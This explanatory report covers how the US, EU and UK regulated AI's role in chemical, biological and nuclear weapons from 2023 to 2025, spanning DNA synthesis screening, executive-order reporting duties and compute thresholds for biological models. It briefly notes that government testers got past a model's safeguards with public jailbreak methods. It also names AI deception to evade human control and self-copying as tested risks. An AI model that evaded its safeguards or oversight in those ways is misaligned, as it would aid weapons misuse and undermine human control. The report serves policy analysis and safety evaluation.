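# Government measures on AI used to design chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2025

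## What is the difference between regulating the AI system and regulating what it designs?

Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom adopted their first measures against the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some of these measures set requirements for AI models and the companies that develop them. Others instead put checks on the physical materials a weapon maker would need, chiefly synthetic DNA, which commercial firms make to a sequence the customer specifies.

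Most of these rules concern biological weapons, partly for reasons that predate AI. A nuclear weapon still requires scarce material and a lot of money. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of Iraq's failed nuclear programme under Saddam Hussein at around $10 billion. By contrast, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using DNA from a commercial supplier. Pathogens can also spread from person to person, unlike toxic chemicals.

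### Two kinds of AI tool

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, divided the relevant AI tools into two classes, and later writers, including CSIS, have kept the division. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can do many unrelated tasks. In biology, they explain, plan and troubleshoot. Biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for the second class, learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. They output sequences or molecular structures rather than advice. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced in February 2025, is a well-known example. It learned from more than 128,000 genomes and can generate new stretches of DNA.

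Sandbrink argued that language models and design tools change the danger in different ways. Past weapons programmes often failed because they lacked know-how, including "tacit" knowledge that nobody had written down. A language model might supply the part of that knowledge that people can put into words, though not the manual skill, and so let more people do what experts can already do. A design tool mostly helps people who already have skills and a laboratory, and might let them make something worse than any agent found in nature. With both together, more people could make such agents.

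He called these risks largely speculative in 2023, and some of that caution still holds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but how much they add to what a person could actually do without them (known as uplift) remains very uncertain. Design tools have advanced faster than many expected. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that these tools could not design a self-replicating pathogen. Later that year researchers used the Evo models to generate whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that result and adds that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen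 that then worked in the laboratory.

The more important difference for a regulator is that developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and a government can require them to test whether the refusals hold. A model of genomes or proteins works on sequences, not on requests in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues point out that it has no representation of the user's intent and no way to refuse. Any safeguard has to come from choosing the training data, limiting who may use the model, or filtering what it generates. CSIS cites a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute, in which fewer than 3 percent of 370 biological models had any safeguards.

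The boundary between language models and biological design tools has become less clear. AI agents can now take instructions in plain English and operate biological tools for a user, so a person may use a design tool through a chatbot. Sandbrink suggested that language models with extra biological training could one day become the most powerful design tools. A rule that names only one class may therefore cover part of the other, or miss a combination of the two that neither developer would recognise as its own product.

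### From design to weapon

Developing and using a weapon involves design, acquisition of materials, production, testing and release. A computer can do most of the design and offer advice at every later stage, but someone still has to do the physical work, such as growing a culture or running a test. AI-generated designs also often fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, stresses that somebody has to synthesise and evaluate a design before anyone knows whether it is useful in practice. Governments can intervene at several points in this process.

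The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, on the theory that a model cannot easily design things absent from its training. But a user with the model's parameters can train it further on the excluded data. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers did so and restored a modest part of the missing ability.

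For the model itself, a government can ask for tests before release, protection of the parameters against theft, or a report that the model exists. Access to the model is a separate matter. A developer can keep a capable system on its own servers and decide who uses it, or publish the parameters, known as open weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer monitor users, withdraw permission or filter results, so Chan and colleagues treat access as the most consequential control on the model side. Open release is also the norm in the field. In one assessment they cite, 61.5 percent of the state-of-the-art biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

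Regulation can also apply after the model, when someone orders materials. A design for an organism or a protein is only text until someone has the DNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA. The supplier can check the order and the customer before filling it, a practice called synthesis screening. The oldest laws apply at the last stage, the weapon itself. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons but has no system of verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections on demand, and international inspectors account for nuclear material. These regimes apply whether or not a computer helped with the design.

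CSIS divides the same process into seven steps and finds that controls on AI models could affect six of them, because a chatbot might answer questions about almost anything, while screening DNA orders affects one. The number of steps does not measure how effective each control is. Someone who uses an open model with its safeguards removed faces no obstacle from model controls at any of the six steps. Screening applies at the step where a digital design has to be made into a molecule, but it has no effect on someone who obtains an agent without ordering DNA.

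### Model-level and order-level rules

These points of intervention fall into two groups. A model-level rule applies to an AI model or its developer and requires reporting a training run, testing for dangerous abilities, building in safeguards, or limiting access. An order-level rule applies when someone orders or makes a physical material. Checks on DNA orders are the main case, but the group also includes rules for benchtop synthesizers, machines that let users make DNA in their own laboratory instead of ordering it.

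Order-level rules originally had nothing to do with AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces them to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus and private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse. The US government issued guidance in 2010. The Department of Health and Human Services updated it in October 2023 with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which set voluntary baseline standards for the industry.

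The 2023 US executive order on AI then joined the two approaches. It placed duties on developers and also directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening DNA synthesis. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gives its aim as managing the risks of AI in synthetic biology, but it put no duty on AI developers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, describes the framework as a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave 26 April 2025 as the date the duty would begin for funded researchers. Nine days after that date, a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

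An order-level rule does not depend on knowing which model produced a design, or whether any model did, so it is as effective against open systems as closed ones. But it only applies to orders placed with suppliers it covers. A model-level rule can apply before a design exists, and it can cover help that involves no order, such as planning advice. It depends on identifying the right models and on their developers still controlling them. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a Harvard report, finds that in the United States safeguards on the most advanced models are mostly voluntary and DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market.

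### Why a list of banned agents is not enough

Governments traditionally control dangerous materials by listing them. The US government lists 63 select agents and toxins, by CSIS's count, and special safeguards apply when a customer orders the genetic material of one. Including items under export control, which matter for international orders, brings the total to about 150. A list is easy to apply, and a supplier can tell whether it has complied, but a list covers only dangers that somebody has already identified.

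An experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022 cast doubt on this assumption. They worked with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new drugs, after a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company how someone might misuse such software. The company's model normally penalises toxicity in candidate molecules, and the team changed it to reward toxicity instead. King's College London, a co-author's university, reports in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) that the model produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. The run took less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software predicted to be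 even more toxic. The team did not make any of the molecules or take the analysis further.

The experiment's policy implications are debatable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that look possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice, and that regulation on this evidence could be premature. She has a point, because the toxicity was only predicted, and a list of banned chemicals fails only if at least one unlisted candidate works. But nobody knows how many of the 40,000 would work, and an authority that adds substances to a schedule one at a time cannot examine them nearly as fast as a model proposes them. The team recommended controls on the models, including vetting users and providing access through a controlled interface. It also observed that firms that synthesise chemicals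 to order faced few checks, so controls at the ordering stage were largely missing too.

In biology, a list can fail in two ways. The first is that a design tool could create a new agent as dangerous as the 63 on the list. CSIS raises this possibility but says it is considerably beyond present systems. The nearer problem is that screening software may miss a modified version of a listed agent. The software has usually recognised listed agents by their resemblance to known sequences, and Sandbrink warned in 2023 that design tools might change the sequence that encodes a toxin while keeping the toxin's structure.

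Chan and colleagues recommend screening sequences for biological function as well as similarity. US guidance has moved partly in this direction with the term "sequence of concern", which means a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin, whether or not the organism is on a list. Function is a better basis for screening, but it is harder to write into law. When CSIS reviewed the guidance in 2025, it found no agreement among companies and agencies on what counts as a sequence of concern, and no standard database of them beyond the official lists.

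### Five questions for every measure

Measures this different are hard to compare by their titles or their ambitions. The same five questions can be put to each of them:

1. Which systems does it cover? A rule for general-purpose models may miss design tools, and a rule that starts at a certain amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run) may miss small, specialised models.
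2. What triggers it? The trigger might be a training run, the release of a model, or an order for DNA above a certain length.
3. What does it demand? A duty to inform the government is much lighter than a duty to test a model or to turn a customer away.
4. Who can enforce it? Voluntary guidance has no enforcer, and a condition on research grants reaches only those who take the money.
5. Does it survive new methods or a new government? A technical standard can go out of date, and one president can undo another's executive order with a signature.

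The newest American measure is a fairly strong rule on what an AI system might design, but it scarcely touches the system itself. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences money must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA). NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, regards the penalties as real, since an institution can lose its funding for up to five years for a violation. The policy must also be reviewed at least every four years, which should help it keep up with new methods. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration can revise it. The Congressional Research Service notes that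 the duties rest on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools or AI models.

The table sets out the main measures by date.

| Date | Measure | Level | Force and later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | US: HHS guidance on screening DNA orders | Order | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | US: executive order on AI (EO 14110) | Model and order | Put reporting duties on developers and called for a screening framework |
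| November 2023 | UK: AI Safety Institute | Model | Tests models with the developers' cooperation |
| 29 April 2024 | US: OSTP screening framework | Order | Condition of federal research funding, due to bind customers from 26 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU: AI Act enters into force | Model | Binding law |
| October 2024 | UK: guidance on screening synthetic DNA and RNA | Order | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | US: revocation of the 2023 AI order | Model and order | Ended the order's reporting duties |
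| 5 May 2025 | US: executive order on biological research (EO 14292) | Order | Told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework |
| July 2025 | EU: code of practice for general-purpose models | Model | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| July 2025 | US: AI Action Plan | Model and order | Recommends government evaluation of models and stricter screening |
| August 2025 | EU: AI Act duties on general-purpose models begin | Model | Binding on providers |
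| July 2026 | US: policy on high-risk life sciences research | Laboratory research | Leaves most purely computational work alone |
| 5 November 2026 | US: national policy on DNA screening | Order | Condition of federal life sciences funding, in full force from October 2027 |

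## What did the 2023 United States order ask of AI developers?

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government what models they were training, how they protected them from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. It did not require developers to ask permission or meet a safety standard.

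An executive order directs federal officials, and it can normally impose duties on private companies only if a statute authorizes it. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Much of the argument over the order was about his use of that law.

### Which models the order covered

The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for the systems it targeted. Under section 3(k), a model must meet several conditions to qualify. It must be trained on broad data, which fits a chatbot trained on much of the internet far better than a model trained only on genomes. It must generally use self-supervision, learning by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, rather than from labels written by people. It must contain at least "tens of billions of parameters", the numerical values that training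 adjusts. The order gives no exact figure, but a model with two or three billion parameters would be too small, however good it was in one field. The model must also be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

The remaining condition is that the model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could also qualify through other tasks that pose such a risk.

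The order's CBRN example describes a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sandbrink associated this danger with language models. The example leaves out the help that design tools might give to experts. A model that helped only experts might still have qualified under the general wording about serious risk, but its developer could more easily have argued that it did not.

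The definition also covers a model that someone could easily modify to gain the dangerous ability, even if the released version lacks it. Models provided to users with technical safeguards are included too, so a company could not exempt its chatbot by training it to refuse questions about weapons.

The definition is hard to apply before a model is trained and tested, because nobody can be sure until then what the model can do. The order required companies to report planned training, so it gave them a test they could apply in advance, based on the number of computer operations the training would use.

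### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring information, on an ongoing basis, from companies developing these models or showing an intent to do so. It covered:

- **Training.** Any current or planned work to train, develop or produce a model, with the physical and cybersecurity protections around the process.
- **Weights.** Who owned and held the model's parameters, or weights, and how the company protected them.
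- **Tests.** How the model performed in red-team testing, and what the company had done to improve the results or meet its safety objectives.

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by a team that behaves as an attacker would. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Department of Commerce, was to write guidance on it. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects. The first was whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The others were software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself. The list did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of the models it covered did.

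The interim wording covered only tests that a company "has conducted". It did not require a company to run tests on biological weapons, and a company that had run none had no results to report. Section 4.2 also set no standard that test results had to meet, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or delay a release. A company could therefore report alarming results and start selling the model the next day without breaching the section.

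Under section 4.2, developers were to report the results of red-team tests. Critics sometimes described a heavier requirement. At a hearing recorded in House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told members that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. The section does refer to future tests based on NIST's guidance, so one could argue that developers would have had to test their models once the guidance was final, but they would still have run the tests themselves.

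### The triggers of 10^26 and 10^23

The order required the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions under which companies had to report a model, and to update them regularly. Until Commerce set them, the order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Whether 10^23 was a good choice depends on which biological models exceeded it.

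The lower threshold fits poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained only on gene or protein sequences hardly uses "broad data", and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The interim clause applies to "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that Biden meant to include such models anyway. But the duty in section 4.2(a) falls on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", and the developer of a specialised protein model could have argued that it was not developing one.

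The order also required reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The interim terms defined this as a set of machines in a single data centre, with fast connections between them and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs take longer because hardware rarely runs at full speed. These reports would have helped officials spot companies able to train a large general-purpose model in secret.

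The cluster reports would have been much less useful for biology. The same cluster would pass 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes, and one a hundred times slower, which nobody had to report, could do it in about 28 hours.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. A permanent reporting system would need a regulation, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that September. According to the bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the purpose was to assess "defense-relevant capabilities" at the frontier of AI research.

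The text appeared two days later as the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run above the threshold, or any large cluster, under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions on training, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and 7 days to clarify an answer. A company that stopped such work would confirm this each quarter for seven more quarters.

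The proposal kept the higher trigger for models and dropped the lower one:

| | Interim terms in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | No trigger; left to "a separate survey" |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, connections over 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, connections over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |
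| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

The 10^23 figure appears only in the rule's introduction, which promises the separate survey without giving a date. The rule itself would have covered a biological model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations, the same threshold as for any other model.

That omission undercut one of the proposal's better features, its broad definition of "company". The definition included universities, research centres and any other organised group, which mattered because academic laboratories build many biological design tools. But such organisations were very unlikely to reach the threshold that would have triggered the rule.

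The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, as two operations. A developer that counted each pair as one and reported 6 × 10^25 operations would actually have used 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the reporting threshold.

Very few developers were near the reporting threshold at the time. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the 10^26 trigger was above "all or virtually all" models then in use. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on paperwork. That is a light burden for companies of this size, although critics call the duty a barrier to innovation. The duty would have caught little in 2024 because it mainly concerned models that companies had yet to train.

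Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule does not appear to have become final. An independent tracker of federal regulations still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. President Trump had revoked the underlying order a year earlier. The January 2024 survey therefore seems to be the only time Commerce compelled companies to report under section 4.2, and there is no sign that the separate survey on biological models was ever sent out.

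### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans in Congress objected within weeks of the order. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that in December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent. He had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor factories. Her objection concerned his priorities and did not address whether the reporting duty was lawful.

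Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the full legal case in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He observed that governments mostly use the Act to prioritise defence contracts, under Title I, or to pay for more production capacity, under Title III. Section 4.2 did neither, and he argued that a new burden on large models would, if anything, discourage production. The order did not say which part of the Act it relied on, but Chilson thought it was most likely section 705, which lets the president collect information from industry. Officials commonly use that section to find out where Title III money should go.

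Twenty state attorneys general had already made similar points in a letter to Commerce. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted their letter at the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing and said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head".

In the introduction to its proposed rule, Commerce cited section 705 of the Defense Production Act as its authority. As quoted in the Federal Register, the section allows the president to require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce argued that defence manufacturers were coming to depend on AI, so the government had to know how many firms were building advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.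 Commerce wanted the red-team results on biological weapons because, it argued, the government also had to prepare industry for the possibility that hostile states or terrorists would use the models to develop weapons.

Commerce has the stronger argument on the wording of the statute, at least for a survey. Section 705 is about information, and nothing in the quoted passage requires the government to be buying or expanding anything. Commerce's argument is weaker on biological weapons. Whether a chatbot can coach a novice through making a pathogen is a question of public safety, and the government would learn little from the answer about the capacity of defence manufacturers. Commerce could point out that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. Even so, quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision of an industry than a study of it, which is close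 to what Chilson feared.

A related objection was that the Act is for emergencies. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, said that the country was not at war and that AI would not go away, so the new powers had no natural end. Chilson added that the United States already led the world in AI and faced no shortage of it. This objection is stronger against the Act's powers of compulsion than against section 705, because the passage Commerce quoted does not require an emergency.

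Chilson and Huddleston also objected that Congress was considering many AI bills and that the president had bypassed it. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that Congress had enacted only 31 laws that session, half of them naming post offices, and that none of the AI bills was likely to pass. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed that the president had turned to the Act because Congress had not acted. Congress's inaction explains the president's choice, but it does not enlarge the powers Congress granted in 1950. Turner Lee recommended that Congress legislate.

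Other critics worried that hackers could obtain the reports. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor, also of Brookings, that a government file on the country's AI computing sites would give foreign hackers a list of targets. She recalled that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. The Act forbids publication of the information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence, but that does not protect it from hackers. The bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to store it.

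The order also raised concerns about precedent. Mace asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand secrets from any new industry, and Chilson answered that the order offered no limiting principle. This concern gained some support in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes the two cases sharply in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Biden had used the information-gathering power in Title VII, which contains section 705, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use the much stronger compulsion power in Title I. But Rozenshtein also thinks Biden's example makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. No court ruled on the reporting duty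 while it lasted.

### The studies of AI and CBRN weapons

Section 4.4(a) of the order was meant to give the government its own view of the risk, beyond what companies reported about their models. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to consult the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside testers, and assess how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons. The Secretary also had to report which types of model might be dangerous and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, deployment, publication or use.

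The department finished the report in April 2024 and published it in June. It concluded that AI could lower the barriers to a CBRN attack for people at every level of skill. It also found gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security that wider use of AI could make more dangerous. Its recommendations relied largely on shared guidelines and closer contact between AI developers and CBRN specialists, two groups that did not yet agree on how to judge the risk. This was a fairly cautious response to an order that had invited proposals for regulation, including required safety evaluations.

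The order also gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies that dealt more directly with biological design tools. The Academies were to examine generative models trained on biological data and consider whether the government's own datasets on pathogens could make such models more dangerous. They published their findings on design tools in March 2025, after the order had been revoked.

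### Voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute

Most of the testing came through the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that the order does not mention. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order. The institute could not require anyone to provide a model, so it relied on voluntary agreements.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. Both tests covered biological and cyber capabilities. In the Anthropic test, the American team also tried publicly known methods of getting around the model's safeguards, which worked in most cases. Section 4.2 of the order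 would have produced this finding only if the company had run a similar test itself.

The institute also wrote the guidance that the order had requested from NIST. Its draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out on 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline. It advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model before building it, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, and delay release until the risk was under control. A second draft in January 2025 added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Both versions were voluntary, and neither was final when the order ended.

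In October 2024, the institute published a request for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The institute asked how developers tested tools such as protein design models for dangerous abilities, what safeguards were practical, and how to weigh them against the needs of research. The request imposed no obligations, but it was the institute's most direct attempt to address these specialised models, which the Commerce rule proposed a month earlier had left for later.

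### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary safety testing. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two leading models before their release, including tests of whether a model could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The Department of Energy would lead classified testing for nuclear and radiological risks. If the institute found that a model could seriously endanger the public, it was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum gave it no power to enforce those recommendations.

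The memorandum also went further into biology than the reporting rule. It asked the National Science Foundation to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models and datasets. Officials had 540 days, until April 2026, to write wider guidance on computational research in biology and chemistry, a deadline well into the next presidential term.

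## Which biological models did the compute threshold catch?

The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 training operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. At least four well-known biological models exceeded that number: Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and AlphaFold 3. Most biological tools used far less compute, including RFdiffusion, a well-known program for designing new proteins.

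### Estimating training compute

Developers do not always publish the number of operations in a training run. For language models, and for models that treat proteins or DNA as a kind of language, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is one unit of training data, usually a word or part of a word in text and often a single amino acid or nucleotide in biology. To make a prediction about one token, the model performs roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

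ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and learned from about 1.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (98 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

Evo 2 has fewer parameters but learned from more data, about 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

The same calculation for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, gives 6 × 10^23. That matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 study that compared nearly a hundred models with the order's threshold.

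The formula works poorly for some biological tools because they pass each example through the same parameters many times. For two of these tools, AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion, the table uses figures from *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American nonprofit.

| Model | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 | Main use |
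|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times higher | Generates DNA sequences; also predicts the effects of mutations |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times higher | Generates proteins |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times higher | Predicts protein properties; can also generate proteins |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 times higher | Predicts the structures of molecules |
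| ESM2-15B | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | Lower | Predicts protein properties; a base for other tools |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10^20 | About 470 times lower | Generates new protein designs |

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of molecules that a user describes, and RFdiffusion proposes new proteins. Of the two, only AlphaFold 3 exceeded the threshold, although Rivera considers the ability to design proteins potentially more hazardous.

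The lower threshold may not have covered even AlphaFold 3. The order referred to biological "sequence" data, but AlphaFold 3 was trained largely on the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other molecules. Its developer, Google DeepMind, could have argued that the threshold did not apply.

The timing also limited what the government could have learned. In 2024, Epoch AI named only one biological model that exceeded the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, finished training it in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, and an American reporting requirement could hardly have applied to them anyway. ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 appeared in 2024, and Evo 2 came out a month after the order ended, though its developers presumably did much of the training before then.

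Epoch AI had reason to expect the threshold to catch many more models. Over a dozen were within a factor of ten of it, and training compute in the field had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, their successors would have crossed the threshold in about a year. But in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov extended the data to more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that most of the growth had come between 2017 and 2021 and that growth had since slowed.

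### How many models have safeguards?

The latest of these studies, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, came out in April 2026 and covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch AI searched roughly 34,000 papers, used language models to select the relevant ones and extract the details, and manually checked every biological model that appeared to have safeguards. That check would remove false positives but would not find safeguards the language models had missed.

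Only 3.2 percent of the models had any documented safeguards, hardly more than in the earlier survey that CSIS cited. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models, which the database also includes. Of these language models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models, or about 17. Only 2.3 percent of all models had a reported evaluation of dangerous abilities before release.

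The models above the threshold were unusual in that their developers had taken some precautions. Evo 2's developers assessed its risks before release and left some viral data out of its training, as EvolutionaryScale did for the open version of ESM3. Google DeepMind at first let outside researchers use AlphaFold 3 only through a server, with a limit of ten submissions a day. The threshold therefore missed nearly all the developers who had taken no precautions. Epoch AI did not assess whether the precautions work.

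### The index of biological tools

In 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The index tried to rate the tools by their potential for misuse, which a count of safeguards does not measure.

Zakaria (2026) outlines the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. It found 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give 1,107) and chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. It scored each of the 57 once for abilities that someone could misuse and once for maturity and availability, then combined the two scores into an overall rating.

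RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools, or 23 percent, "Red", its highest rating. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case assessment, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues describe 61.5 percent of the dangerous tools as fully open source, which corresponds to eight of the 13 Red tools. Of all 57 tools, 82.5 percent had at least one open component.

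The scoring method probably raised the open share among Red tools, 61.5 percent. Availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. Chan and colleagues also report that a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with its accessibility, which is a better guide to developers' behaviour. In this small sample, at least, developers did not restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly.

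The index also complicates the distinction between design and prediction, because several Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Such a tool could help an attacker choose among variants from another source, even if it generates none itself.

Nobody outside the project can say how many of the 13 Red tools exceeded 10^23 operations, because the index does not name them. In a hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to avoid giving attackers a guide. The number is probably small because, as Zakaria notes, developers can build many design tools with modest computing resources. RAND is turning the index into a continuously updated observatory, with summaries for the public and detailed assessments for trusted governments.

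### The argument over compute thresholds

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will need before starting it, and a regulator can repeat the calculation. Neither has to know what the model will be able to do. Rivera, who opposes such thresholds, accepts that compute is much easier to measure than risk.

A large training run is also hard to hide. Training xTrimoPGLM-100B occupied 768 specialised Nvidia chips for more than five months. Scale also improves ability somewhat, since that model scored higher than the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. These points are much stronger for a threshold of 10^26 operations than for one of 10^23, which a large cluster could pass in minutes.

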